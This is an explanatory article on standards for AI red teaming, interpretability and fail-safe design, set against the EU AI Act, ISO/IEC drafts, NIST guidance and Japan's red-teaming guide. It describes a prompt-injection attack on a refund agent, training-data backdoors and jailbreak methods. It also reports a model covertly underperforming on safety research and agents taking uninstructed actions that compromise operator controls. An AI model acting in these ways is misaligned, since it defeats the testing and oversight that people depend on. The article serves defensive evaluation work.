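# Standards guidance on AI red teaming, interpretability and fail-safe operation

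## What standards guidance is and why it covers these three subjects

Standards guidance is advice, usually voluntary, that a standards body or government institute publishes on how to do something. In artificial intelligence (AI), it has begun to cover three ways of making systems safer. Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. Interpretability means understanding a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Fail-safe operation means that a system enters a safe state, where the risk of harm is acceptably low, when it or its operators detect a fault or a loss of control. Most of this guidance is only a few years old, and European law already refers to standardised test methods that standards bodies are still writing.

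### Who writes it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish most of the international documents. Their members are national standards bodies. They run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) deals with AI. SC 42 and the software engineering subcommittee prepared ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), the overview volume of a series whose part 7 covers red teaming.

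In Europe, the general standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications, writes European standards on AI security. The prefix EN marks a European standard, and ISO's glossary describes EN standards as mandatory for CEN members. These members are national standards bodies, which must adopt each EN standard as a national standard. Companies may ignore an EN standard, but they have a good reason to follow it if it becomes a harmonised standard. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

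The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, works without national delegations. Its members join working groups directly.

In the United States, this guidance comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST publishes guidance under its own name and also submits early texts, called "zero drafts", to standards bodies led by the private sector. One of its task groups writes these drafts, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. ExecutiveGov also reported that NIST's AI centre started an initiative in February 2026 to promote industry-led standards for AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools.

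That centre has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). By 16 October 2026 it was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Just over two weeks earlier, President Trump had signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term implies no level of ability. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explained that it covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI and that agencies need not revise older documents, so American guidance now uses both terms. On its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards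 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre says it will write guidelines on the security of these systems, test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and help NIST secure American "dominance" of international standards. Other countries have comparable institutes. The best known, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models and publishes its methods but is not a standards body.

### From proposal to publication

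According to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, ISO, IEEE and other bodies develop standards in the same six broad stages, starting with a proposal that must be accepted. ISO/IEC (2026) give the steps in their procedural rules.

A proposal normally goes to a 12-week ballot. It passes if two thirds of the participating national bodies that vote are in favour and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) name experts to do the work. A vote against counts only with a written justification. The experts, who act in a personal capacity, write and revise a working draft until they reach consensus. The committee then circulates a draft to the national bodies for at least eight weeks and has to respond to every comment. An enquiry draft and a final draft follow before publication. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically,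 unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results on a proposed test does not count towards the limit, which could prove useful in a field whose tests are still unsettled.

IEEE can take longer. It authorised work on its fail-safe standard, IEEE 7009, in June 2017 and published it in July 2024. Generations of AI models are replaced in that time, so a standard that listed particular attacks or models would probably be out of date by the time it was published.

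Some guidance can be published faster than a full international standard. ISO and IEC can publish a technical specification (TS) when they lack the support for a full standard or when the subject is still developing, and a committee may issue its final working draft as a TS. The whole testing series, including the part on red teaming, uses this format. A TS requires less agreement than an international standard. Two may compete on the same subject, though neither may contradict an existing international standard. A technical report (TR) ranks below a TS. It presents information and may not contain requirements or even recommendations. NIST doesn't need a ballot of national bodies. It posts a draft, collects comments and revises. It is doing this with SP 2400-801, a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a harmful task. Comments close on 22 February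 2027.

### "Shall", "should" and what an assessor can check

In standards documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, according to a drafting aid from ANSI, the American member of ISO. The ISO/IEC drafting rules define a requirement as a statement of "objectively verifiable criteria" that must be met without deviation to claim conformity. A developer can therefore ignore every "should" in a document and still truthfully claim to conform to it, and a document with no "shall" contains nothing to conform to. A standard imposes no duty by itself, so even a "shall" binds only those who choose to claim conformity, although a law or contract that refers to the standard can make it binding on others.

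A requirement is verifiable if an assessor who has the evidence can tell whether the developer met it. ISO/IEC ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" for this reason. Suppose a standard is meant to protect an online shop's customers from its chatbot. "The chatbot shall be adequately resistant to manipulation" is not verifiable, because two assessors could disagree without either being wrong. A verifiable requirement would be "Five people who had no part in building the chatbot shall attack it for 40 hours each, and the developer shall keep every transcript." This is a process requirement, a rule about what people do, and the assessor checks it against records. An outcome requirement is a rule about how the product behaves, such as "Under attack protocol P, the chatbot shall disclose another customer's data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts."

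ISO/IEC prefer standards to specify outcomes wherever possible. In their example, it is better to require that a table withstand a stated load than that it have four wooden legs, because the maker is then free to find a better design. They acknowledge that testing for outcomes can be complicated, slow and expensive, and that for some products, such as pressure vessels, inspectors also have to check the manufacturing.

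AI models resemble the pressure vessel more than the table, because nobody can try every input and a flaw can go undetected in any test of the finished product. Even in the simplest case, showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. Those trials must also be a fair sample of real use, which an attacker's inputs never are. ISO/IEC also tell drafters not to specify a product's reliability if no known method can verify it in a reasonably short time. Under that rule, a standard today should not include the requirement "the model shall never deceive its operator", even though the result is desirable.

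Tests also lose their value when developers know them. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argued in a comment to NIST that red teaming works only if developers do not know the testers' methods, since they may otherwise tune a model to pass, even unintentionally. But an outcome requirement can hardly serve as a standard if developers cannot read it in advance. One option is to publish the protocol and keep the test items secret. NIST took a step in this direction in July 2026 with a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov.

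Developers largely choose their own measurements and publish them in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The ISO/IEC rules allow something similar for complex products, where a standard may simply require the supplier to state performance data measured in a specified way. The rules don't allow this for health and safety requirements. If drafters apply the same principle to AI safety, a standard will have to set a pass mark rather than only require disclosure.

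### The three subjects and how they fit together

The US government defined AI red teaming in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often carried out under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. The flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and the definition lost its official standing in the United States. The definition was also too loose to serve as a requirement, because an afternoon of testing by the developer's own staff would meet it as well as three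 months of work by outsiders.

Apollo Research, which complained to NIST that few authoritative definitions existed, defined red teaming more narrowly. In its account, red teaming searches for a specific capability and can show that the capability exists, but does not estimate how often it will appear in ordinary use. Benchmarking estimates that frequency by running a model on a fixed range of inputs. A red team's success rate is therefore not a forecast of real incidents.

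Interpretability is likely to be confused with explainability. ISO/IEC define explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand, and they add that an answer to "why?" need not show that the decision was the best one. For example, a bank gives an explanation when it tells an applicant that a short credit history counted most against the application. This doesn't require anyone to look inside the model, whereas interpretability means looking inside to find out why the model produced its result. Neither guarantees the other, since a system may give a clear but false account of itself, and a researcher may trace a computation correctly in terms that mean nothing to the bank's customer.

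A gas hob is a simple example of fail-safe operation. The heat of the flame on a sensor keeps a safety valve open. If a draught blows the flame out, the sensor cools and a spring closes the valve, so the gas stops even if nobody notices. The designers planned for what would happen after a draught rather than preventing it. IEEE 7009 (IEEE, 2024) is a standard for building mechanisms of this kind into autonomous systems.

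Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. Testers hide an instruction in a customer's complaint, and the agent pays out €5,000. Red teaming has found a fault but hasn't explained it. The agent may have mishandled one odd phrase, or it may obey any instruction it reads. Blocking the phrase fixes the fault only in the first case. Examining the model's internals might show which explanation is right. In the meantime, a spending cap that freezes the agent's account limits the loss in either case.

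Each method makes up for something the others lack. Apollo Research pointed out that when a test finds nothing, the model may lack the dangerous property or the test may have missed it, and recommended adding interpretability methods "as they improve". Because those methods still need to improve, developers also need a third defence, fail-safe operation, that works when testing and interpretation have both failed. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took this view in their October 2026 practices for handling incidents during agent training and evaluation. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies tell developers to design controls expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

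The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. They do not count actions that an attacker prompted, so the refund above would fall outside the definition. If a red team only plays the hostile customer, its tests will not cover the incidents that a shutdown procedure based on this definition is meant to handle. Guidance on red teaming or fail-safe operation therefore needs to state whether it means attacker-prompted actions or uninstructed ones.

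### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, touches on all three subjects in Article 55, which applies to models, and Articles 13, 14 and 15, which apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs outside safety checks under EU laws listed in the Act, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing or running critical infrastructure. The Act makes exceptions for systems on that list of uses that pose no significant risk.

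Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may show that they comply by relying on a code of practice, such as the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

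Article 13 comes closest to interpretability. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that help them do so. In the terms used above, this is mostly explainability. A provider could comply without examining the inside of a neural network.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that cuts the power therefore meets this requirement only if the system is harmless without power.

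Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. "May" is the weakest of the three verbs, so a provider who reaches the required robustness by other means needs no such plan.

The separate rules for models and systems apply oddly to a general-purpose agent that writes software. If the agent is built on one of the most powerful models, Article 55 requires that model's provider to adversarially test it and document the testing, but Article 14 does not require a stop procedure for the agent unless someone uses the agent for a high-risk purpose.

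The Act also uses the kind of wording that ISO/IEC forbid their own drafters to use, such as "sufficiently strong". Article 13 requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent", and Article 15 requires them to be "as resilient as possible". Lawmakers can write this way because they expect standards to supply the measurable criteria, a task that JTC 21 has for high-risk systems. Where the standards themselves use only terms like "appropriate" and "adequate", the assessor still lacks those criteria.

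### The main documents in late 2026

The table lists the four articles alongside the main guidance. Several entries are broader than the subject they are listed under. For instance, ETSI's EN 304 223 is a general security standard for AI. It has 13 principles, ranging from secure design to the end of a system's life, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*.

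| Subject | Document | Publisher | Status in late 2026 | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | AI Act, Article 55 | European Union | In force | Binding on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Red teaming | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | Published July 2025 | Voluntary; providers can use it to show compliance with Article 55 |
| Red teaming | TS 42119-7, red teaming of AI systems | ISO/IEC | In draft | Voluntary |
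| Red teaming | TS 42119-2, overview of testing AI systems | ISO/IEC | Published November 2025 | Voluntary |
| Red teaming | SP 2400-801, evaluating uplift | NIST | Draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027 | Voluntary |
| Red teaming and security | EN 304 223, security of AI | ETSI | Published | Voluntary for companies |
| Interpretability | AI Act, Article 13 | European Union | In force; duties start in stages | Binding on providers of high-risk systems |
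| Interpretability | TS 6254, explainability and interpretability | ISO/IEC | Published 2025 | Voluntary |
| Interpretability | IR 8312, principles of explainable AI | NIST | Published 2021 | Voluntary |
| Fail-safe operation | AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | European Union | In force; duties start in stages | Binding on providers of high-risk systems |
| Fail-safe operation | IEEE 7009-2024, fail-safe design | IEEE | Active | Voluntary |
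| Fail-safe operation | TR 5469, functional safety and AI | ISO/IEC | Published 2024 | None; information only |
| Fail-safe operation | Key practices for incident readiness and response | NIST, NSA and CISA | Published October 2026 | Voluntary |

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to computer security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cyberattacks that involve AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

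## Setting up a red-team exercise: scope, attackers, access and stopping rules

Before a red-team exercise begins, guidance has to specify what the team tests, which attackers it imitates, which harms count, how much access and time it gets, and what happens when it finds something dangerous. These choices largely determine what the team finds. A team with an afternoon and a public chat window may find nothing wrong with a system that a team with a month and the source code could break.

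### The draft international standard

A joint working group of SC 42 and the software engineering subcommittee is writing the ISO/IEC document on AI red teaming, TS 42119-7. ETRI, a South Korean electronics and telecommunications research institute, proposed it, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. The document entered the work programme as a newly registered project (stage 20.00) on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body DIN, still listed it as an approved work item. If the 36-month limit runs from registration, the group has until April 2028 to reach the approval stage.

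According to its scope statement, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is meant to provide guidance, procedures and recommendations for red teaming all types of AI systems, but the statement doesn't mention requirements. The scope statement of *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which covers systems that turn text prompts into text, lists "requirements and guidance". Unless Part 7 goes further than its scope statement, a regulator or customer who wants a binding duty will have to write it separately.

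The scope covers three phases of an exercise (planning, execution and reporting) and calls for methods aligned "as appropriate" with ISO/IEC 29119, a series of software testing standards. The second part of the series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, has separate processes for managing tests and running them. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, follows a similar order. Its 15 steps fall into three groups, which correspond roughly to the other two schemes as follows.

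| Phase | Processes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2 | Steps in the Japanese guide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Test strategy and planning; test environment and data management | 1–5: decide to form a team, allocate money and people, write the plan, prepare the environment, confirm the escalation flow |
| Execution | Test design and implementation; test execution; test monitoring and control | 6–10: develop risk scenarios, turn them into attack scenarios, carry these out, keep records, wrap up |
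| Reporting | Test incident reporting; test completion | 11–15: analyse results, report them, plan improvements, follow up |

The 29119 series fits red teaming least well in the middle phase, when testers design and run the tests. Ordinary software testers derive a test from a specification and compare the result with the one they expected. Nobody has a specification of how a language model should answer every possible sentence, and an attacker chooses each attempt after seeing the response to the last one, so design and execution alternate. The series allows for this as exploratory testing. A plan for exploratory testing can't list every test in advance, but it can set the team's aims, access and hours, and the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded.

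Part 7 does not yet settle whether a red team should only find faults or also measure them. Apollo Research's distinction would leave measurement to benchmarking. But Part 8 builds on Part 7 and lists red teaming as a method of quality assessment, so its users will probably expect measurements. The two aims conflict in practice. To find faults, a team should pursue whatever looks weak, but the resulting record shows little about how often the system fails. Measuring that requires repeating fixed attempts under fixed conditions, which will miss any weakness nobody thought to list.

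A standard could ask the team to search freely for attacks first, then repeat each promising one a set number of times. The Japan AI Safety Institute already recommends clear criteria for success and a matching number of repetitions, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. If an attack works one time in 20, a team must try it at least 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work.

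### Model, system or agent

Part 7 also does not specify whether the team tests a model or the system built around it. The scope statement refers to systems throughout, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of models. A model provider who followed a purely system-based standard might not produce the evidence Article 55 requires.

The Japanese guide favours testing the whole system. Many companies rent a language model from another company over the internet, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a well-tested model doesn't make the rest of the system secure. It asks the team to obtain system and network diagrams and trace where the model's output goes, because harmful output can cause damage if another program runs it as code or sends it to a database as a query. The team also checks what permissions each plug-in has. Companies that have fine-tuned a model (trained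 it further on their own data) need tests designed for the altered version.

Testing the whole system can also give misleading results. If a filter catches every harmful answer the model produces during the exercise, the team may report that the system is safe even though the model is still faulty. The harmful answers will reach users when someone gets around the filter or connects the model to a product without one. A careful plan therefore tests both the model and the whole system, and records which of them each finding applies to.

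Two other guides divide the target into layers. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025. The guide covers the model, its implementation, the surrounding infrastructure and behaviour while the system is running. On 7 July 2026 South Korea's science ministry and the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA) published a guide that defines targets in four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026). Layers help an assessor because a standard can require the plan to name each one and justify leaving any untested. Without such a rule, a developer can leave out the weakest part and still report that the system passed.

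For agents, the plan should also set how long each run lasts. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. A plan for an agent that will work unattended for two days should therefore include two-day runs, even though they use up the budget faster than short conversations.

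The plan must also identify the version under test. The Japanese guide calls for the first exercise before release and lists events that may justify another, including further training, new security measures and changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The system prompt may change weekly in a commercial product, so requiring a full exercise after every edit would be unworkable. A shorter retest after each change is a reasonable compromise, because without one a developer could rely on a report about a system that has since changed.

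### Attackers and harms

A threat model describes who might attack or misuse the system, and their access, skill and aims. For the shop's refund agent, one attacker might be a customer with an ordinary account and no technical training who wants to be refunded twice. Another might be a criminal group that can plant text in documents the agent reads and keep trying for months. A red team that imitates only the customer does not test the attacks the criminal group would use.

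NIST supplies a common vocabulary for these descriptions. NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On 9 November 2026 the agency released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102e2026, which focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft has an index of attacks and a new one for attacks on agents, so that other documents can refer to individual entries. Apostol Vassilev, who presented the 2025 edition for NIST, said that edition's index would also help companies build products that check compliance.

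This makes the taxonomy useful alongside a standard that takes years to write. The standard can require a team to consider every entry in the current index and explain any it leaves out, while NIST updates the index. But the index includes only attacks that someone has already described. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that NIST's AI centre ran its own tests of agent hijacking, in which data that an agent reads contains malicious instructions, and concluded that evaluations need to anticipate weaknesses that may not be known yet. The plan should therefore reserve some hours for attacks that are not in any index.

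Red teaming is unsuitable for finding some attacks. An attacker who tampers with training data can give a model a hidden fault that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers such tampering very hard for a red team to detect unless the team already has specific information, such as a known example of the tampered data. If the threat model includes this attacker, the plan should assign the problem to people who can inspect the data. Otherwise, readers of the final report may think the team ruled out something it had almost no chance of finding.

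The plan also has to list the harms the exercise covers, and the guides differ on which to include. The Japanese guide covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety and security. South Korea's is a security guide. MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026) reports that the ministry described red teaming as a way to find security vulnerabilities from an attacker's viewpoint. An exercise confined to security could pass a recruitment system that rejects qualified women, because no attacker is involved. A buyer can't tell from the word "red-teamed" in a contract whether the team checked for this kind of harm.

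General headings such as "fairness" are still too broad to test. In the Japanese procedure, the team starts with a heading, identifies the information or function at risk, and then writes a risk scenario followed by an attack scenario. For the refund agent, "privacy" might become "the agent tells one customer another customer's address". The guide also treats a leak of internal details as a fault even when it harms nobody directly, because an attacker may use it to prepare a more serious attack.

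To cover control incidents, a team also needs some runs with no attacker, because harm can occur without an attack. Testers could give the refund agent a legitimate task, block the normal way of completing it, and see whether the agent breaks a rule to finish.

### What testers may see and change

Security specialists call an exercise black-box if testers know nothing of the system's internal structure, white-box if they know it well and grey-box if they know part of it. The Japanese guide uses all three terms. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes the same range in the American taxonomy, where the terms apply to attackers. These labels don't fully describe an exercise, because a tester who has read the whole design may still be allowed only to type into the public chat window. A standard therefore has to specify both what testers know and what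 they can do.

Testers who have only the public interface learn what an outsider could achieve against all the defences together. Removing the safeguards shows testers what the model could do if those defences failed, but not how hard the defences are to defeat. Access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, lets testers retrain the model or use the weights to construct attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that attacks through altered inputs succeed more often when the attacker knows the weights. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, so a developer may insist that testers use them only on its own machines.

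A sensible minimum is to give testers as much access as the strongest attacker in the threat model. If a developer plans to publish the weights, testers need them too, since anyone will be able to retrain the model and remove its safeguards. For a closed model the minimum is lower, but there is a good case for exceeding it, because inside knowledge partly makes up for testers having only a few weeks when real attackers can keep trying for years and share what they learn.

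Recording the access that each finding required is useful because some faults found with inside knowledge might never be found by an outsider. Testers can then repeat the attack through the public interface. If it still works, developers can no longer object that an outsider might never find the fault. Otherwise, they have learned which defence is stopping the attack and what would happen without it.

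### Skills and independence

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide says the people who plan and carry out attacks should know attack methods, real cases and defences. It also calls for experts in the field where the system will be used, such as doctors, pharmacists and lawyers for a health product. Without them, a security specialist might get a medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose and not notice the danger. The guide sets no minimum experience or team size, so an assessor could not use it to reject a team as unqualified.

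Attackers must also be independent of the manager responsible for developing or providing the system. In the Japanese procedure, that manager still supplies information, provides the test environment, looks after the release schedule and has a say in the scope and length of testing. Some involvement is unavoidable because nobody else knows the system as well, but it also allows someone with a launch date to meet to shorten the exercise or narrow its scope. The guide calls for "appropriate involvement", which no assessor can check. A standard could instead require the plan to record every exclusion, the reason for it and the name of the person who decided.

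Outside testers are more independent but bring contractual problems. The guide advises developers to include contract terms on confidentiality, security measures, subcontracting, audits and liability. A confidentiality clause protects the developer's secrets, but it can prevent testers from telling anyone outside the company about a fault that the developer chooses to ignore. The contract should therefore name at least one person outside the project, such as a board member or a regulator, whom the testers may always contact.

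A guide achieves little if nobody has to use it, as South Korea's case shows. A month after the guide appeared, Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that the country had no procedure for verifying AI models before release. Its AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models, but it had not evaluated any Korean model before launch.

### Human and AI attackers

The Japanese guide allows attacks by hand, by automated tools and by AI agents. According to Money Today's *AI agent takes on hacker role* (2026), KISA planned to pilot agents in the second half of 2026 in simulated break-ins that assess companies' security, which human specialists had carried out by hand.

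AI attackers can run thousands of attempts overnight, vary the wording of each, and repeat the exercise cheaply whenever the developer changes the product. Human attackers are useful for recognising harms that nobody put in the plan. A former fraud investigator, for example, might see that an apparently harmless refund policy would help someone launder money. A model can suggest such cases too, but a person has to judge whether they matter to the business and its customers.

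An AI tester may also not always do its best. In OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), a model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable.

These were research tasks, so the result doesn't show that the model would hold back as a red teamer. But red teaming is similar enough for the result to matter, because it is safety work that asks a model to do things that look harmful out of context. The team can see an open refusal in the record and give the job to someone else, but a model that covertly underperforms reports few findings, which makes the system under test look safer than it is.

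A team could look for the problem by giving its AI tester the same work under two framings, but few exercises are large enough for this to work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need roughly 490 independent items under each framing.

Planting faults is a way to check a red team that takes fewer resources. Before the exercise, someone outside the team puts known weaknesses into a copy of the system. The share the team finds helps show how far to trust a report that it found no faults in the real system. Such a report is some evidence of safety if an AI tester found 18 of 20 planted faults, but means little if it found only six. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and a model may search more thoroughly if it detects signs of a check. The method also works for human testers, who can be tired, bored or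 anxious to please a client.

On present evidence, AI attackers should supplement human testers, not replace them. People can reproduce an attack that an AI tester demonstrates, so the finding is useful even if the tester can't be trusted. A report that it found nothing deserves much less trust unless human checks or tests with planted faults have shown that it was trying.

### When to stop and whom to call

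The simplest stopping rule is a budget, such as 200 hours. An assessor can check it easily, but the number is arbitrary, and a team may spend all 200 hours on one part of the system. A coverage rule requires the team to try every scenario in the plan, though it may do so superficially. A third rule ends testing once the team stops finding new faults. This ties the length of testing to the state of the system, but it lets a weak team finish early because that team soon stops finding faults.

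A quiet period is also weaker evidence than it appears that few faults remain. Suppose a team finds new faults at a steady average rate and then finds none for 40 hours. At 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as about three divided by 40, or one new fault every 13 hours. At that rate, a group of criminals working full time could soon find one. A better stopping rule requires a minimum number of hours and full coverage of the plan, and adds time whenever the team finds a serious fault near the end. Even then, as the Japan AI Safety Institute points out, there is no guarantee that real attackers will fail just because every attack in the exercise did.

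Testing may also have to stop early because it has become dangerous. The risk depends on where it takes place. A live system has real defences and staff, which matters because testing under the Japanese guide also covers how well an organisation responds to attacks, but it has real customers too. A staging environment, a close copy used for testing, protects them if it is truly separate. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company's executive, describes tests of Anthropic's models in which a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions said they were in an offline simulation. A plan should require someone to test the separation shortly before the start, rather than rely on what each side believes the other has done.

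The Japanese guide puts the escalation flow at step 5, before the first attack. This is the right place, since a tester who finds a fault that exposes real customers should already know whom to call. The plan needs a named contact with the authority to suspend the system, a deadline for reaching that person, and a rule for warning outsiders. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, which suggests that this rule needs a deadline too. The plan should also say who may restart the exercise. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA leave this to the organisation's leadership, according to the National Law Review.

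### A clause that an assessor could check

Suppose the shop's contract for its refund agent states only that "the system shall be red-teamed". The table replaces that sentence with requirements and the evidence for each. The numbers are illustrative, and a standard would set them according to how much harm the system could do.

| Subject | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The team shall test the agent with the model, instructions, tools, filters and spending cap that the shop will use. After a change to any of these, it shall retest for at least 20 hours. | List of versions, signed before and after testing |
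| Attackers | The team shall test at least 20 scenarios each for a dishonest customer, an outsider who plants text in material the agent reads, and an agent that meets an obstacle with no attacker present. | Threat model and transcripts |
| Coverage | The plan shall list every entry on agents in the current NIST index and give a reason for each one that the team will not try. The team shall spend at least 40 hours on attacks outside the index. | Plan and time records |
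| Harms | An attack succeeds if the agent pays any money that is not owed, discloses another customer's data or changes a record without authority. | Criteria dated before the first attack |
| Access | The team shall spend at least 80 hours with a customer's access only, and at least 80 with the agent's instructions and tool list and with its filters switched off. | Account permissions and time records |
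| Testers | Five people shall work for at least 40 hours each. None shall have helped to build the agent or report to the manager responsible for its release. One shall have investigated payment fraud for at least two years. | Contracts, CVs and organisation chart |
| Effort | An outside party shall plant 10 faults in a second copy of the agent. The developer shall report how many the people found and how many any AI testers found. AI testers' hours shall not count towards the minimum. | Sealed list of faults |
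| Environment | The team shall use invented customers and money. In the 24 hours before the start, someone who did not build the environment shall confirm that the agent cannot reach the internet. | Signed result of the connection test |
| Stopping | Testing shall continue until the team has used its hours and covered the plan. If an attack succeeds in a new way in the last 20 hours, the team shall add 20 more, up to a total of 300. | Dated log of attacks |
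| Escalation | A tester who finds a fault that affects real customers shall call the named duty manager within one hour. That manager shall have the power to suspend the agent and shall record a decision within 24 hours. | Call log and decision record |

An assessor can check nearly all of this from documents, without deciding whether the testing was "adequate". A common format would make these checks easier. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, the published overview of AI testing, already supports standardised test records for audits, and the Japan AI Safety Institute includes sample deliverables for each phase in an annex to its guide.

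Meeting these requirements would also cost much more than meeting the original sentence. Two hundred hours of skilled work may be reasonable for an agent that handles millions of euros but not for one that recommends films. A standard could set two or three levels of effort. It could tie each level to a measurable feature of the system, such as the largest sum the system can spend without approval, because many developers would choose the lowest level if the choice were theirs.

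The clause sets no pass mark, so a developer could meet every requirement, discover a dozen ways to extract money and still release the agent the next day. The contract also needs to state which results must delay release.

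## Measuring and reporting red-team results

A rule about which results must delay a release usually needs a number. Red teams often report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under stated conditions. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as another customer's address, and an attempt is one try at getting it. Suppose testers pursue 50 goals, try each one ten times, and succeed exactly once on ten of the goals. The ASR is 20% if they count goals and 2% if they count attempts, so a developer whose contract requires "an attack success rate below 5%" passes or fails depending on which figure it reports.

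### Why published rates often cannot be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) examined well-known studies of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They concluded that many comparisons between published jailbreaking rates have no sound basis.

An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of an underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two ASRs can be compared if the underlying probabilities describe comparable things ("conceptual coherence") and if each rate measures its own probability accurately ("measurement validity"). They illustrate the problem with medical trials. Survival rates of 65% on a new treatment and 40% on an old one don't show which treatment is better if researchers counted survivors after two years on the new treatment and after three on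 the old. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but they still wouldn't be comparable.

To define that probability, a red team has to specify which responses count as a success, which harmful requests it uses and in what proportions, and what the attacker knows and can do. It also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal. Usually one success is enough, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts.

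In 2023, researchers compared two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. The researchers reported success on 31% of requests for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that the second attack was more effective. But they drew only one response per request for GCG. For Generation Exploitation they drew 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. If each response has even a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries as well.

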